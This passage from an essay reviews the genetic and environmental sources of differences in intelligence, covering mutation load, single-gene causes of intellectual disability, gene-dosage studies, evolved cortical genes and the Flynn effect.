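Common alleles account for the remaining three quarters of the heritability detected in the reasoning test, and strong selection against harmful mutations can't explain them. Selection against these alleles may be too weak to keep them rare. According to the essay, the typical variant behind a complex trait reduces its carriers' number of children by between 0.001% and 0.01%. In a population with a long-term effective size of 15,000, chance affects an allele's frequency more than selection does when that reduction is below about 0.003%, so many slightly harmful alleles can become common. *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* (2026) makes a case for stronger selection on brain-related traits, but the essay's figure for the typical reduction there is only about 0.01%, which is still too small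 to keep every such allele rare.

Alleles that lower intelligence could also stay common if they helped in some other way. Besides the link with autism from the previous section, Deary and colleagues report a slight link between variants for higher intelligence and anorexia. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* finds few such disadvantages overall, and the rare variants that lower intelligence seem even less likely to bring benefits. Chen and colleagues checked carriers of rare variants in their eight strongest genes for 3,150 other traits. People with a broken copy of KDM5B also had a weaker grip and lower bone density.

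These side effects suggest that selection may have removed many of the alleles for reasons other than intelligence. Fenner and colleagues found that, even in people without schizophrenia, truncating variants in genes linked to the illness lowered g by 0.27 SD, about four times as much as truncating variants in sensitive genes generally. If people with schizophrenia have fewer children because of it, selection will keep such variants rare whether or not intelligence itself ever affected reproduction. So mutation load can cause differences in intelligence without any selection for intelligence.

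The direction of selection may also have changed. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA*, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues (2024) compared the DNA of 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years with that of 6,510 living people. They looked for alleles that had steadily become more or less common. Alleles now associated with higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and higher income tended to have become more common. The researchers caution that these traits were measured in modern industrial societies, so nobody knows how the alleles affected farmers 5,000 years ago.

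Recent selection of this kind fits well with the survival of common variation, because fourteen thousand years is only about 500 generations. In that time, the allele in the previous section's example, which gives its carriers 0.05% more surviving children, would rise from a frequency of 50% to only about 56%. A reader of the essay asked whether selection in one direction would also produce a larger share of rare variants than the essay predicts, since its model assumes that selection favours intermediate values. It might, but 500 generations is too short for weak selection to make many common alleles rare.

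### What share of the variation is load?

Rare alleles probably cause about a quarter of the inherited differences in intelligence, though the share could be about half, based on Hill and colleagues' results. Some of these alleles may be harmless or even helpful, so the share caused by harmful mutations could be a little lower.

If rare variants explain 14% of the variance in an error-free test, removing them from everyone would lower the SD of IQ from 15 to 13.9. With Hill and colleagues' higher figure of 23%, it would fall to 13.2. Either way, people without rare harmful mutations would still differ almost as much as people do now. This is a serious problem for Barnett's claim that people with no broken parts would be extremely similar in their ability to learn, at least if "broken parts" means rare mutations. It is less of a problem for Grace's argument, which requires only that some of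 the spread come from damage.

The load theory could explain more of the variation if common alleles are harmful too. Chen and colleagues found some support for this. People with truncating variants in genes near the common variants associated with schooling also had lower reasoning scores. Some common alleles may therefore disrupt the same genes more mildly.

But that would put the average person near the bottom row of the table, with a thousand or more slightly harmful alleles, and nobody would ever have had an undamaged brain. Grace's rocket car with the broken fuel tank was easy to repair because a mechanic could see how the other cars worked. If every car had a thousand small faults, the mechanic would have no good copy to compare them with, and repairing the design would be hard to distinguish from improving it.

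## Severe impairment from single genes and chromosomes

In some people, geneticists can identify one large genetic fault rather than many small ones. Many of them have an intellectual disability, which means an IQ below about 70 and difficulty with everyday skills, both beginning in childhood. *Advances in understanding*, a 2016 review, puts mild disability at an IQ of 55 to 70, moderate at 40 to 55 and severe at 25 to 40. An IQ of 50 is 3.3 SDs below the mean, as far from average as an IQ of 150.

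### Five conditions

In phenylketonuria (PKU), a person inherits two faulty copies of the gene for a liver enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, which is in almost all protein-rich food. Without the enzyme, phenylalanine builds up in the blood, enters the brain and disturbs its development, including the insulation of nerve fibres. The fault is in the liver, and the instructions for building the brain are intact.

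In fragile X syndrome, cells switch off a single gene, FMR1, because three letters of DNA, CGG, repeat more than 200 times at its start. The gene's protein normally limits how much of certain other proteins synapses make. Without it, neurons still form and reach the right places, but many of their contact points stay long and thin, as in an immature brain. Men are usually more affected than women because the gene is on the X chromosome, and men have only one.

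People with Down syndrome have a third copy of chromosome 21, which carries more than 200 protein-coding genes. Their cells make too much of many of these proteins, and this alters the activity of genes on other chromosomes. Vilardell, Rasche and colleagues (2011), in *Meta-analysis of heterogeneous Down Syndrome data*, combined 45 data sets and found 324 genes across the genome with consistently altered activity.

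In 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, one copy of chromosome 22 is missing a stretch of DNA, usually about three million letters long and containing around 40 genes. Heart defects are common, and roughly a quarter of adults with the deletion develop schizophrenia or a similar illness.

Primary microcephaly has the largest effect on brain size. The most common cause is damage to both copies of the gene ASPM, which helps the cells that produce neurons divide evenly. Without it, these cells stop multiplying too early and the cortex gets far fewer neurons.

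| Condition | Brain size | Typical IQ |
|---|---|---|
| PKU, untreated | Near normal | Below 50 |
| PKU, diet from the first weeks of life | Normal | Normal range |
| Fragile X syndrome, men | Normal or slightly large | 40 to 50 |
| Down syndrome | Moderately reduced | About 50 |
| 22q11.2 deletion | Slightly reduced | 70 to 75 |
| Primary microcephaly (ASPM) | Often about half | 40 to 70 |

These figures are rough, and people with the same condition differ widely. IQ tests are also imprecise at this level, because only about 1 person in 2,300 should score below 50 on a normal curve, and a norming sample of 2,000 therefore contains about one. Many people also manage daily life better than their scores suggest.

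Brain size is a poor guide to the severity of these conditions. Men with fragile X syndrome have brains of normal size but usually score lower on IQ tests than people with a 22q11.2 deletion, whose brains are slightly small. Many people with ASPM microcephaly have brains not much heavier than a chimpanzee's, yet they learn to look after themselves and to talk, which no chimpanzee can do. Much of human ability evidently comes from the brain's design rather than its size.

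All these people have the brain parts that Yudkowsky lists for Einstein and the village idiot. Yet a person with fragile X syndrome can score 50 IQ points lower than an unaffected brother because of one repeated stretch of DNA. At the bottom of the human range, a tiny difference in design can go with a very large difference in performance. Step 3 of the narrow-range argument therefore doesn't follow from step 2, whichever of the argument's critics is right about everyone else.

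### One inserted letter

The change can be even smaller. In 2024 two teams linked a common form of intellectual disability to RNU4-2, a gene that makes a short piece of RNA instead of a protein. This RNA is part of the spliceosome, the machinery that cuts unneeded stretches out of the working copies of genes. One paper, *Mutations in the U4 snRNA gene RNU4-2*, compared 41,132 non-coding genes in 5,529 people with intellectual disability and 46,401 without. RNU4-2 accounted for by far the most cases, with new mutations in 47 of the affected people, and other collections brought the total to 73. The second paper is Chen, Dawes and colleagues (2024), *De novo variants in the RNU4-2 snRNA cause a frequent neurodevelopmental syndrome*.

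*Saturation genome editing of RNU4–2* reports that the harmful changes cluster in 18 letters of the gene. These changes cause moderate to severe delay, low muscle tone, difficulty with speech, overly slow head growth after birth and often seizures. Hussain, Ilyas and colleagues (2026) report in *ReNU Syndrome and the RNU4-2 Mutation* that most people with the syndrome have the same single inserted letter. They estimate that the gene explains about 0.4% of undiagnosed neurodevelopmental disorders. No gene outside the sex chromosomes was known to explain more. Geneticists had missed it because they mostly read only the exome.

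*Systematic analysis of snRNA genes reveals frequent RNU2-2 variants* (2026) describes 141 people with variants in a related gene, RNU2-2, which may be almost as common a cause.

The number of known intellectual-disability genes depends on how strict the list is. *Using Whole Exome Sequencing to Identify Genetic Causes of Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2025) gives a figure of more than 1,500. *Systematic analysis of genetic and phenotypic characteristics* (2025) lists 1,773 genes for neurodevelopmental disorders, a broader category. In *Evidence for the additivity of rare and common variant burden*, Urpa, Kurki and colleagues (2024) included only genes with strong evidence and an effect on the brain or cognition, which left 1,142. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so damage to about 6% to 9% of them is known to cause intellectual disability or another serious neurodevelopmental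 disorder.

### Predicting IQ from the genes that are missing

The 22q11.2 deletion is a copy-number variant, a stretch of chromosome that is missing or duplicated. Most such variants are too rare to study individually, and the total amount of DNA a person has lost is a poor predictor of IQ. In *Genetic copy number variants, cognition and psychosis*, which pools ten studies with 18,847 people, IQ had a correlation of only −0.04 with the total length of deletions and practically none with the total length of duplications.

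Sébastien Jacquemont's group in Montreal looked instead at which genes each variant contains. Huguet, Schramm and colleagues (2021), in *Genome wide analysis of gene dosage in 24,092 individuals*, studied 20,151 people from the general population and 3,941 from autism studies. Together these people had 13,001 deletions and 15,856 duplications, which covered 36% of the coding genome. The team scored each gene's sensitivity by how rarely a broken copy turns up in large DNA databases. They then added up the scores of the genes in each variant and fitted a straight line to the test results:

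change in IQ = −2.6 × (sensitive genes deleted) − 0.8 × (sensitive genes duplicated).

By this formula, a deletion that removes eight sensitive genes lowers IQ by about 21 points on average. The effects were about the same in people with and without autism. In another 132 families, the team compared carriers with relatives who didn't have the variant, and the losses were 2.2 and 1.0 points per sensitive gene.

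A refined version of the model treats 256 known intellectual-disability genes separately. Deleting a sensitive gene from this group lowers IQ by about 20 points, and duplicating one lowers it by about 9. Huguet and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the published IQ losses for 47 recurrent variants, including Down syndrome, and found a type of correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They call this 78% accuracy, which is misleading because individual predictions can still be well off. But it is impressive that adding up the effects of individual genes works for a whole extra chromosome. If the genes interacted strongly, large variants should have been much more or much less harmful than the sum of their genes' effects.

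Huguet and colleagues also estimate that losing one copy of any of about 10,000 genes, half of all protein-coding genes, lowers intelligence. This estimate may be too high. They divided genes into four groups by sensitivity and found that deletions in three of the groups lowered scores on average. Those three groups contain 10,184 genes, but 7,442 of them are in the least sensitive of the three, and deletions in that group could lower scores on average even if most of its genes had no effect.

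Deletions and duplications together explained only about 0.6% of the variance in intelligence, since the harmful ones are so rare.

### Too little and too much

Even when losing a copy of a gene lowers intelligence, an extra copy usually doesn't raise it. Kumar, Kazem and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror effect of genomic deletions and duplications on cognitive ability*, sorted genes into 180 overlapping sets by the region of the cortex where they are most active, and tested them in about 260,000 people. Deletions significantly lowered ability in 128 of the sets and duplications in 112. The sets most sensitive to deletion tended to be the least sensitive to duplication, but neither missing nor extra genes generally raised ability.

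In an Icelandic sample described in *Dose response of the 16p11.2 distal copy number variant*, the median IQ was 101.5 for people without the variant, 93 for the twelve people with a duplication, and 68.5 for the four with a deletion.

This pattern suggests that the usual dose of most genes is close to the best one. A deletion halves the dose and a duplication raises it by half. If the usual dose were exactly the best, and harm grew with the square of the logarithm of the ratio of the new dose to the usual one, a deletion would do 2.9 times as much harm as a duplication, since (ln 0.5)² / (ln 1.5)² = 2.9. Huguet and colleagues measured a ratio of about three.

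But if the harm grows with the square of the plain percentage change, a ratio of three puts the best dose 12.5% above the usual one. A small increase would then help, even though both large steps would be harmful. So these studies are good evidence against easy gains from whole extra genes, but hardly any evidence against Hsu's idea of gains from thousands of small adjustments.

### Why nobody has found a single change that helps as much

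Among about 258,000 people, geneticists have linked nine deletions and ten duplications to lower ability, and only one variant, a duplication on chromosome 2, to higher ability. Only 36 people carried this duplication, which contains four genes. With so few carriers, the margin of error for their average is about 5 IQ points either way, and the estimated benefit is probably too high, because effects that stand out in a large search tend to be overestimated. Half of the people studied were over 60, so the duplication may slow decline instead of raising ability in the first place. No single genetic change is known to raise a living person's IQ by 30 or 50 points, though some lower it by that much.

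We would expect this if Mitchell is right that a brain is easier to damage than to improve and that natural selection has already spread the most helpful mutations to everyone.

Another reason is that hardly anybody has looked for mutations that greatly increase ability. Clinics collect DNA from thousands of children with unexplained disabilities, which is how the RNU4-2 teams found 73 people with the same rare condition. No clinic collects DNA from children who are inexplicably far more able than their parents. If each DNA letter mutates once per 100 million transmissions from parent to child, about 50 living people should have any particular single-letter change as a new mutation, provided the change is compatible with life. A study of a million people would have less than a 1% chance of including one of them.

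One indirect test is to look at the families of very able people. If these people mostly owed their ability to new mutations, their brothers and sisters would be close to average. *Genetics and intelligence differences* describes Swedish data from 370,000 pairs of siblings and 9,000 pairs of twins, in which high intelligence ran in families just as much as ordinary intelligence did. This makes it unlikely that single mutations explain the ability of many people in the top 4%, the group the study examined. The data can't rule out a mutation that explains one genius in a million.

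### Genes that enlarged the human cortex

Some single genetic changes must have helped during human evolution, because human brains grew larger. The neurons of the cortex come from stem and progenitor cells that multiply before birth. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* (Mora-Bermúdez and Huttner, 2022) discusses genes that are active in these cells and exist only in humans. One is ARHGAP11B, which arose about five million years ago when part of an older gene was copied. A later change to a single DNA letter gave it a new function. When researchers added it to the developing brains of mice, ferrets and marmosets, the progenitor cells multiplied more.

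Another is NOTCH2NL, a family of near-identical genes that keep progenitor cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. These genes lie around 1q21.1, a region of chromosome 1 that is deleted or duplicated in some people. *The psychiatric phenotypes of 1q21 distal deletion and duplication* reports that the heads of 34 people with a duplication were, on average, about 3.4 SDs larger than those of 35 people with a deletion. The adults with a duplication did not have higher IQs than the comparison group, while those with a deletion had lower IQs. Only a few adults took the tests, and the region contains other genes, so this is limited evidence about NOTCH2NL itself. But it counts against the idea that more of what enlarged the human brain would automatically make people more intelligent today.

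The evidence on TKTL1 is disputed. Nearly all living people have a version of this gene whose protein differs from the Neanderthal one by a single building block. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version produced many more progenitor cells and neurons in animals and in organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish). They suggested it had helped enlarge the frontal lobes.

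Other researchers replied that some living people have the Neanderthal version. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues, 2025) found 62 carriers among about 450,000 people in UK Biobank. The gene is on the X chromosome, so the 16 male carriers have only the Neanderthal version. In brain scans of five unrelated carriers, the size and thickness of the frontal lobes were mostly within the middle half of the normal range. Four of nine men with the Neanderthal version had a college degree.

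The samples are tiny. With nine men, the true share of graduates could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Still, if one letter of TKTL1 made a large part of the difference between Neanderthal and modern minds, these men should stand out, and they don't. The gene could affect early growth in a way that later development makes up for, or its effect could depend on the rest of the Neanderthal genome.

ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL are better examples of helpful changes that have spread to nearly everyone. The lack of known helpful mutations in living people therefore doesn't show that the brain's design is hard to improve.

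### Are severe and mild disability the same thing?

In 1938 the geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed that most intellectual disability is the low end of ordinary variation, while severe disability has separate causes. Researchers can test this by looking at siblings' scores. If a person scores low because of many inherited variants, their brothers and sisters share about half of those variants and should also score below average. If the cause is a new mutation or an injury at birth, the siblings should score about average.

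Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum*, using military records from Sweden and Israel that covered more than a million pairs of siblings. In Sweden, the brothers of men in the bottom 3% had scores equivalent to an average IQ of about 86, and in Israel about 84. The 400 siblings of people with severe disability in Sweden scored slightly above average.

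Reichenberg and colleagues say that the same was true in Israel, but their figures don't quite support this. The 297 Israeli siblings averaged 4.90 on a nine-point scale, against 5.49 for the population. The gap is 0.3 SD, or 4 to 5 IQ points, which is much too large to be chance in a sample of this size. These siblings were still far closer to average than the siblings of people with mild disability, so the contrast holds in both countries.

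A condition can still be inherited when siblings have average scores. Untreated PKU is inherited, but a brother with at most one faulty copy of the gene will have a normal score, and a brother with severe disability would be missing from the data. Other evidence for new mutations is stronger. Wright (2013) describes two sequencing studies that found such mutations in about half of people with severe disability who had no large genetic disruption. Twin data are also consistent with new mutations, which identical twins usually share and fraternal twins usually don't. Plomin (2022), in *The origins of intellectual disability*, discusses a Swedish study of 37,787 people diagnosed with intellectual disability. If one identical twin had the condition, the other did 73% of the time, compared with 9% for fraternal twins.

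Plomin says that about 10% of people diagnosed with intellectual disability have a severe or profound disability, and that the other 90% are at the low end of the normal distribution. The second claim is too simple, because single genes also cause some mild disability. *Clinical and genetic characterization of intellectual disability* (2026) reports a single-gene cause in 13% of 366 patients with mild disability, compared with 21% of 355 patients with more severe forms.

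Urpa and colleagues found a similar overlap among 1,096 patients in northern Finland, half of them with mild disability. They identified a probable single-gene cause in 24% of those with mild or unspecified disability and 32% of those with more severe forms. Some of these are not the real cause, since people without a disability sometimes carry similar variants. Common variants that lower test scores were also more frequent in the patients than in other people, and the two kinds of risk added to each other. The study was too small to show whether common variants matter less in severe disability.

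The same genes can affect both people diagnosed with a disability and people without a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues had linked eight genes to ordinary test scores, and they found that the Finnish patients with truncating variants in those genes had five times the odds of a developmental or intellectual disability. A serious genetic fault doesn't determine a person's score, however. *Dystrophin Gene Mutation Location and the Risk of Cognitive Impairment* reports IQs for 62 boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which a fault in a single gene damages the muscles and often affects the brain. About 24% scored below 70, but 8% scored above 110.

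The mix of causes changes gradually across the range of intelligence. A single large genetic fault is common among people with severe disability, fairly unusual in mild disability and rare in the ordinary range. The gap between severe disability and average intelligence therefore has mostly different causes from the gaps within the ordinary range. Fragile X can lower IQ by 50 points, but the size of that one gene's effect doesn't explain the difference between an average student and a brilliant one.

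### What treatment can restore

PKU is the closest real case to Grace's rocket car with the broken fuel tank. Hospitals test newborns' blood, and babies with PKU start a diet low in phenylalanine within weeks. They still have the faulty gene, but they grow up with IQs in the normal range, sometimes a few points below those of their unaffected siblings. The diet makes a difference of 50 points or more because they had everything else needed to build an ordinary brain from the start.

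An adult who starts the diet after an untreated childhood may become calmer and more attentive, but regains little of the lost IQ. The instructions for building the brain were intact, but too much phenylalanine damaged it as it grew.

In other conditions, the grown brain may be better able to recover. Rett syndrome, which mostly affects girls, is caused by damage to the gene MECP2. In 2007, Adrian Bird's group in Edinburgh switched the gene back on in mice that were already seriously ill, and most of their symptoms disappeared. The neurons were already in place and needed only the missing protein. However, treatments that work in mice can fail in people, as did one class of drugs that had reversed many signs of fragile X syndrome in mice.

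Antisense drugs, a newer kind of treatment, are short strands designed to bind to a gene's RNA. They can reduce a harmful protein or increase a scarce one. *Systematic analysis of genetic and phenotypic characteristics* estimates that about a third of neurodevelopmental disorders could suit this approach, based on their genes and variants rather than on results in patients.

None of this would help much in primary microcephaly. The damage to an embryo's two copies of ASPM may involve only one or two DNA letters, but most cortical neurons form before birth, and no existing drug can replace neurons that never formed.

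## Rising test scores without genetic change: the Flynn effect

Outside cases like these, some writers think that much of the difference between people is learned.

### Learning ability and competence

In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Barnett uses the engineer Eric Drexler's distinction between the capacity to learn and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly but an expert intelligent for doing something well. Magnus Carlsen would beat Barnett at chess blindfolded, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five, and Barnett has hardly played. Barnett thinks a fairer comparison would be between Carlsen and experts who have practised for as long.

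Barnett predicts that people with the same background knowledge and motivation will learn new tasks at about the same rate. The evidence for this is mixed, as we saw with students using educational software. Barnett also predicts that most people could learn anything the most able people can if they really tried, whereas a mouse could never learn chess.

The second prediction fails for many people with severe intellectual disability, who can't learn to read despite years of teaching. Barnett would attribute this to broken parts. About everyone else, he quotes the educator Sal Khan, who says that about 15% of people in western Europe could read 400 years ago. A priest of the time might have guessed that 20% or 30% were capable of it, but today almost everyone reads. Khan suspects that we make the same mistake about calculus. Schooling did reveal an unsuspected ability to read, but children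 who have all learned to read still differ widely in how much they understand.

Learning ability and competence are also hard to separate, because knowledge makes further learning easier. Suppose two people start with the same knowledge, and one person's grows by 20% a year while the other's grows by 22%. After 20 years the second person knows about 39% more, although their rates of learning were nearly the same.

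If much of the gap between people is learned, changing what a whole population learns should change its test scores without any change in its genes. Something like this happened during the twentieth century.

### What Flynn found

James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, noticed that people usually score higher on old intelligence tests than on new ones. Publishers reset the average to 100 for each new version, so if a group averages 100 on a new test but 114 on an old one, the population's scores must have risen by about 14 points between the two norming samples. According to Reason magazine, Flynn reported in 1984 that Americans had gained this much between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points per decade.

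In 1987 Flynn used a second method, comparing generations who took the same version of a test. Many countries test all their young men for military service, so he could compare large and fairly complete groups. He found gains in 14 countries. Some of the largest were on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. The average score of Dutch conscripts rose about 20 points in 30 years.

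Flynn didn't believe that the Dutch had become that much more intelligent. If the whole distribution moves up by 20 points, the share of people above the old 140 mark rises from 0.4% to 9%. The Netherlands should therefore have had many geniuses, but nobody had noticed them. Graham (2001) quotes his conclusion that IQ tests don't measure intelligence itself, only something with a weak causal link to it.

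### A century of gains

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples, totalling almost 4 million people from 31 countries, covering 1909 to 2013. It distinguished fluid tests, which require reasoning but little prior knowledge, from crystallised tests, which draw on knowledge such as vocabulary. Full-scale scores combine several kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Gain per decade | Time to gain 15 points at that rate |
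|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 4.1 points | 37 years |
| Spatial | 3.0 points | 50 years |
| Full-scale | 2.8 points | 54 years |
| Crystallised | 2.1 points | 71 years |

Over the whole period, full-scale scores rose by about 2 SDs. The gain per decade was under 1 point early in the century, about 7 points between the mid-1920s and 1935, 2 points from then until 1947, 3 points until 1976, and 2.3 points after that. Gains on crystallised tests had almost stopped by the end, at 0.4 points per decade from 1987 to 2011.

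### Too fast for genetic change

At 3 points per decade, the average rises by 15 points, or one SD, in 50 years. That is only about two generations. Breeders estimate how quickly selection can change a trait with the formula

change per generation = heritability × (average of the parents − average of their generation),

where parents with more children count for more. A rise of 7.5 points per generation at a heritability of 50% requires parents who average 15 points above their generation. That would happen if only the most intelligent 38% of people had any children, twice in a row. Nothing like this took place. If people 1 SD more intelligent have 5% more surviving children, as we supposed earlier, the average rises by less than 0.4 points per generation, and a gain of 15 points takes about 1,000 years.

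Genetic change could also have raised scores without selection. As people moved around more and married relatives less often, inbreeding did less harm. But Pietschnig and Voracek cite an estimate that this could add only about 3 points in 50 years, even under ideal conditions.

The best direct test comes from Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), who compared brothers in Norway in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*. Full brothers draw their alleles from the same two parents, so the younger doesn't get better genes on average when scores are rising, or worse genes when they are falling. A trend caused by genetic change between families should therefore disappear when we compare brothers.

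Among Norwegian conscripts, the average IQ score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Both the rise and the fall appeared within families, among brothers born in different years. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019), a summary of their study, Bratsberg and Rogeberg explain that the decline among brothers looked much smaller than the decline across families until they made several corrections. One correction accounted for men with missing scores, who had become more numerous and tended to have low-scoring brothers. The two trends matched completely only after the corrections, but a decline among brothers appeared even without them.

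Low-scoring men in Norway also had fewer children than other men, which contradicts the theory that the decline came from less intelligent people having larger families.

### Slowdowns and reversals

Test scores have also fallen outside Norway. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites one review that found falling scores in seven European countries and another that found them in 13 countries on several continents. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) found that German secondary-school students' scores on reasoning with figures fell by about 5 points in ten years. The later group had lived through the pandemic's school closures, which may partly explain the drop.

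But the newest studies don't show a general decline. *No Age of Inattention* (2026) compares Austrian adults tested in 2025 with matched samples from 2000 to 2004. Selective attention had improved by the equivalent of about 2 IQ points, the ability to ignore interference was unchanged, and sustained attention had possibly fallen by about 4 points. Among Europeans over 50, scores mostly rose between 2005 and 2022, with the largest gains in verbal fluency, the ability to produce many words quickly. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* describes these gains as improvements in specific skills that people's surroundings demanded, not in general intelligence.

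### Did general intelligence rise?

A higher test score can mean that people have more general ability, or g, or only that they have become better at that kind of question. Neuroanthropology's *The Flynn Effect* (2008) describes a related paradox, one of several that troubled Flynn. Scores on some parts of IQ tests rose much faster than scores on others, which seems odd if g lies behind all the parts.

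Researchers study this with a simple model of each part, or subtest:

score = a + λ × g + error,

where a is the score we expect from a person with average g, and λ is the subtest's loading, which measures how strongly it depends on g. A test has measurement invariance if a and λ are the same for every generation. Two people with the same g then have the same expected score whenever they were born, and a change in average scores reflects a change in average g.

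Suppose three subtests have g loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and average g rises by half an SD. The subtests should then rise by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 SDs. If the first hardly changes while the last rises by a whole SD, something other than g has changed.

*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) examined five sets of test data from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. It found that measurement invariance failed, so a rise in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure couldn't fully explain the score gains. g could still have risen alongside changes in particular skills.

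Flynn's favourite example of how such a skill can change comes from Similarities, a subtest that asks what two things have in common. A person in 1900 who was asked about dogs and rabbits might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Flynn thought that people in 1900 knew this but considered it unimportant, and that modern schooling and work had taught later generations to sort things into abstract categories.

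*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) used data from 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive versions of a children's IQ test between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose by about 3 points per decade of birth, but dropped when a newer version with stricter norms came into use. At age 8, the two changes of version together lowered scores on the Similarities subtest by the equivalent of about 18 IQ points, but had no detectable effect on the Vocabulary subtest.

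For eight of the 11 subtests, the gain differed from what the rise in g would predict. Scores generally rose more than expected on subtests that use pictures and puzzles, and less than expected on verbal ones. Most of these differences were modest, at 1 to 3 points per decade. Some may come from the model, which had a single general factor and fitted the data poorly. The results are consistent with a mixture of a broad rise and changes in specific skills.

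Some psychologists call test score gains "hollow" if they don't reflect a rise in g. Giangrande and colleagues reasonably object that childhood iodine deficiency also harms some abilities more than others, yet that harm is real. A person who gets better at abstract reasoning puzzles has gained something, even if they don't improve at every other task.

Pietschnig and Voracek argue that the gains weren't on g because scores rose least on crystallised tests, which they treat as the best measures of g. But many researchers consider matrix puzzles an excellent measure of g, and scores on those rose the most. The measurement studies are therefore better evidence than this comparison between tests.

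The Norwegian army has used the same test since 1954. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise in scores came mainly from matrix puzzles and the later decline mainly from the word and number tests. They conclude that changes in g explain neither. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions two likelier reasons for the decline: outdated words in the vocabulary test and young people's reliance on digital tools for arithmetic. Comparisons between brothers show that something in the environment lowered the scores, but the cause may only have been that fewer people used words from the 1950s.

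Another idea is that people have become more specialised. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, compare this to a decathlete who trains mainly for the javelin. The athlete's total improves at first, but the javelin result becomes a poorer guide to the other nine events. If people specialise, scores on different tests should likewise become less closely correlated. In *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, which covers Austria from 2005 to 2018, the correlations weakened somewhat as scores rose. But Oberleiter and her colleagues found no such change among 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, most of whose scores had also risen. Their sample was small and highly selected, so specialisation remains plausible but uncertain.

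### Did brains change too?

The Flynn effect is good evidence for learning only if people's brain hardware stayed about the same. Genes hardly changed, but children in many countries ate better, caught fewer infections and eventually breathed in less lead, so their brains may have developed better.

*Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* (DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues, 2024) examined brain scans of 3,226 people from a long-running health study in Massachusetts. After adjustment for age and sex, the space inside the skull averaged 1,234 millilitres for people born in the 1930s and 1,321 for those born in the 1970s, an increase of 7%. People born later were also taller, but most of the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for height.

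The changes in the brain itself are less clear. White matter increased by about 8%, and grey matter in the cortex by only 2%, which could have been due to chance. The cortex also appeared to become 21% thinner while its surface grew by 15%. But these figures depend heavily on the adjustment for age, because the people born in the 1930s were about 70 when scanned and those born in the 1970s were about 46. Without the adjustment, the average thickness was almost the same in both groups. Skull size is more reliable because it hardly changes during adult life.

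The increase of 87 millilitres is about 0.7 SDs. If the correlation of 0.276 from UK Biobank measures how much larger brains raise scores, this growth would add 0.7 × 0.276 × 15, or about 3 IQ points. At 3 points per decade, scores would rise by 12 points over the same four decades, so brain growth could account for about a quarter of the rise. This estimate is generous, because some of the correlation probably has other causes.

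A 2016 study that Flynn co-authored gives lower figures. According to TU Chemnitz, it attributed almost 13% of the British gain between 1932 and 2008, and about 3% of the German gain between 1956 and 2008, to heavier brains. These shares come to roughly 1 point and 0.2 points.

However, better nutrition could improve synapses or the insulation of nerve fibres as well as brain size, and there are no synapse counts for people born in 1900. So we can't assume that learning explains all of the gain that didn't come from larger brains.

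### Which causes fit the pattern?

Better nutrition and health explain some facts that schooling can't, such as the gains Pietschnig and Voracek cite among infants, who hadn't started school. The slower gains around the Second World War also fit this explanation, since many people went hungry, although the war disrupted schools too. In several studies, low scorers gained almost twice as much as high scorers, as we would expect if the worst-fed children benefited most. Better teaching for struggling pupils would have the same effect.

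Computers and video games can't have caused the early gains, because the fastest rise came before the Second World War. In rural Kenya, scores rose by about 25 points between 1984 and 1998, when few people there had either. Smaller families are also an unlikely cause, because since 1960 the gains have if anything been larger in countries with higher birth rates.

Part of the rise may come from more guessing rather than greater ability. Many tests are multiple-choice, and people have become more willing to guess when they don't know the answer. Studies that correct for guessing find smaller but still substantial gains.

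Schooling has the strongest direct evidence. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, pooled 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people. Intelligent children tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison of graduates with early leavers would exaggerate the benefit. They therefore used three kinds of study that reduce this problem:

- Some studies tested people before and after their schooling diverged, and compared those who had started with similar scores. Each extra year added about 1 point.
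- Other studies examined laws that made children stay in school longer, whatever their ability. Each extra year added about 2 points.
- A third group compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. They were almost the same age but had a year's difference in schooling, and the extra year was worth about 5 points.

The third figure is probably too high for lasting effects, because researchers tested these children while they were still in school. The second is the most useful for explaining the Flynn effect, since much of the growth in schooling came from similar laws. If average schooling rose by four years in half a century, a gain of 2 points per year of schooling would account for 8 of the 15 points gained.

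There are two reasons to be cautious about attributing the rise to schooling. Schooling should most improve crystallised scores, which measure knowledge, but fluid scores rose faster. And Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary found in an earlier study of older Scots that education improved particular skills but not g. Schools may still have raised fluid scores by teaching children to think in abstract categories, as Flynn believed.

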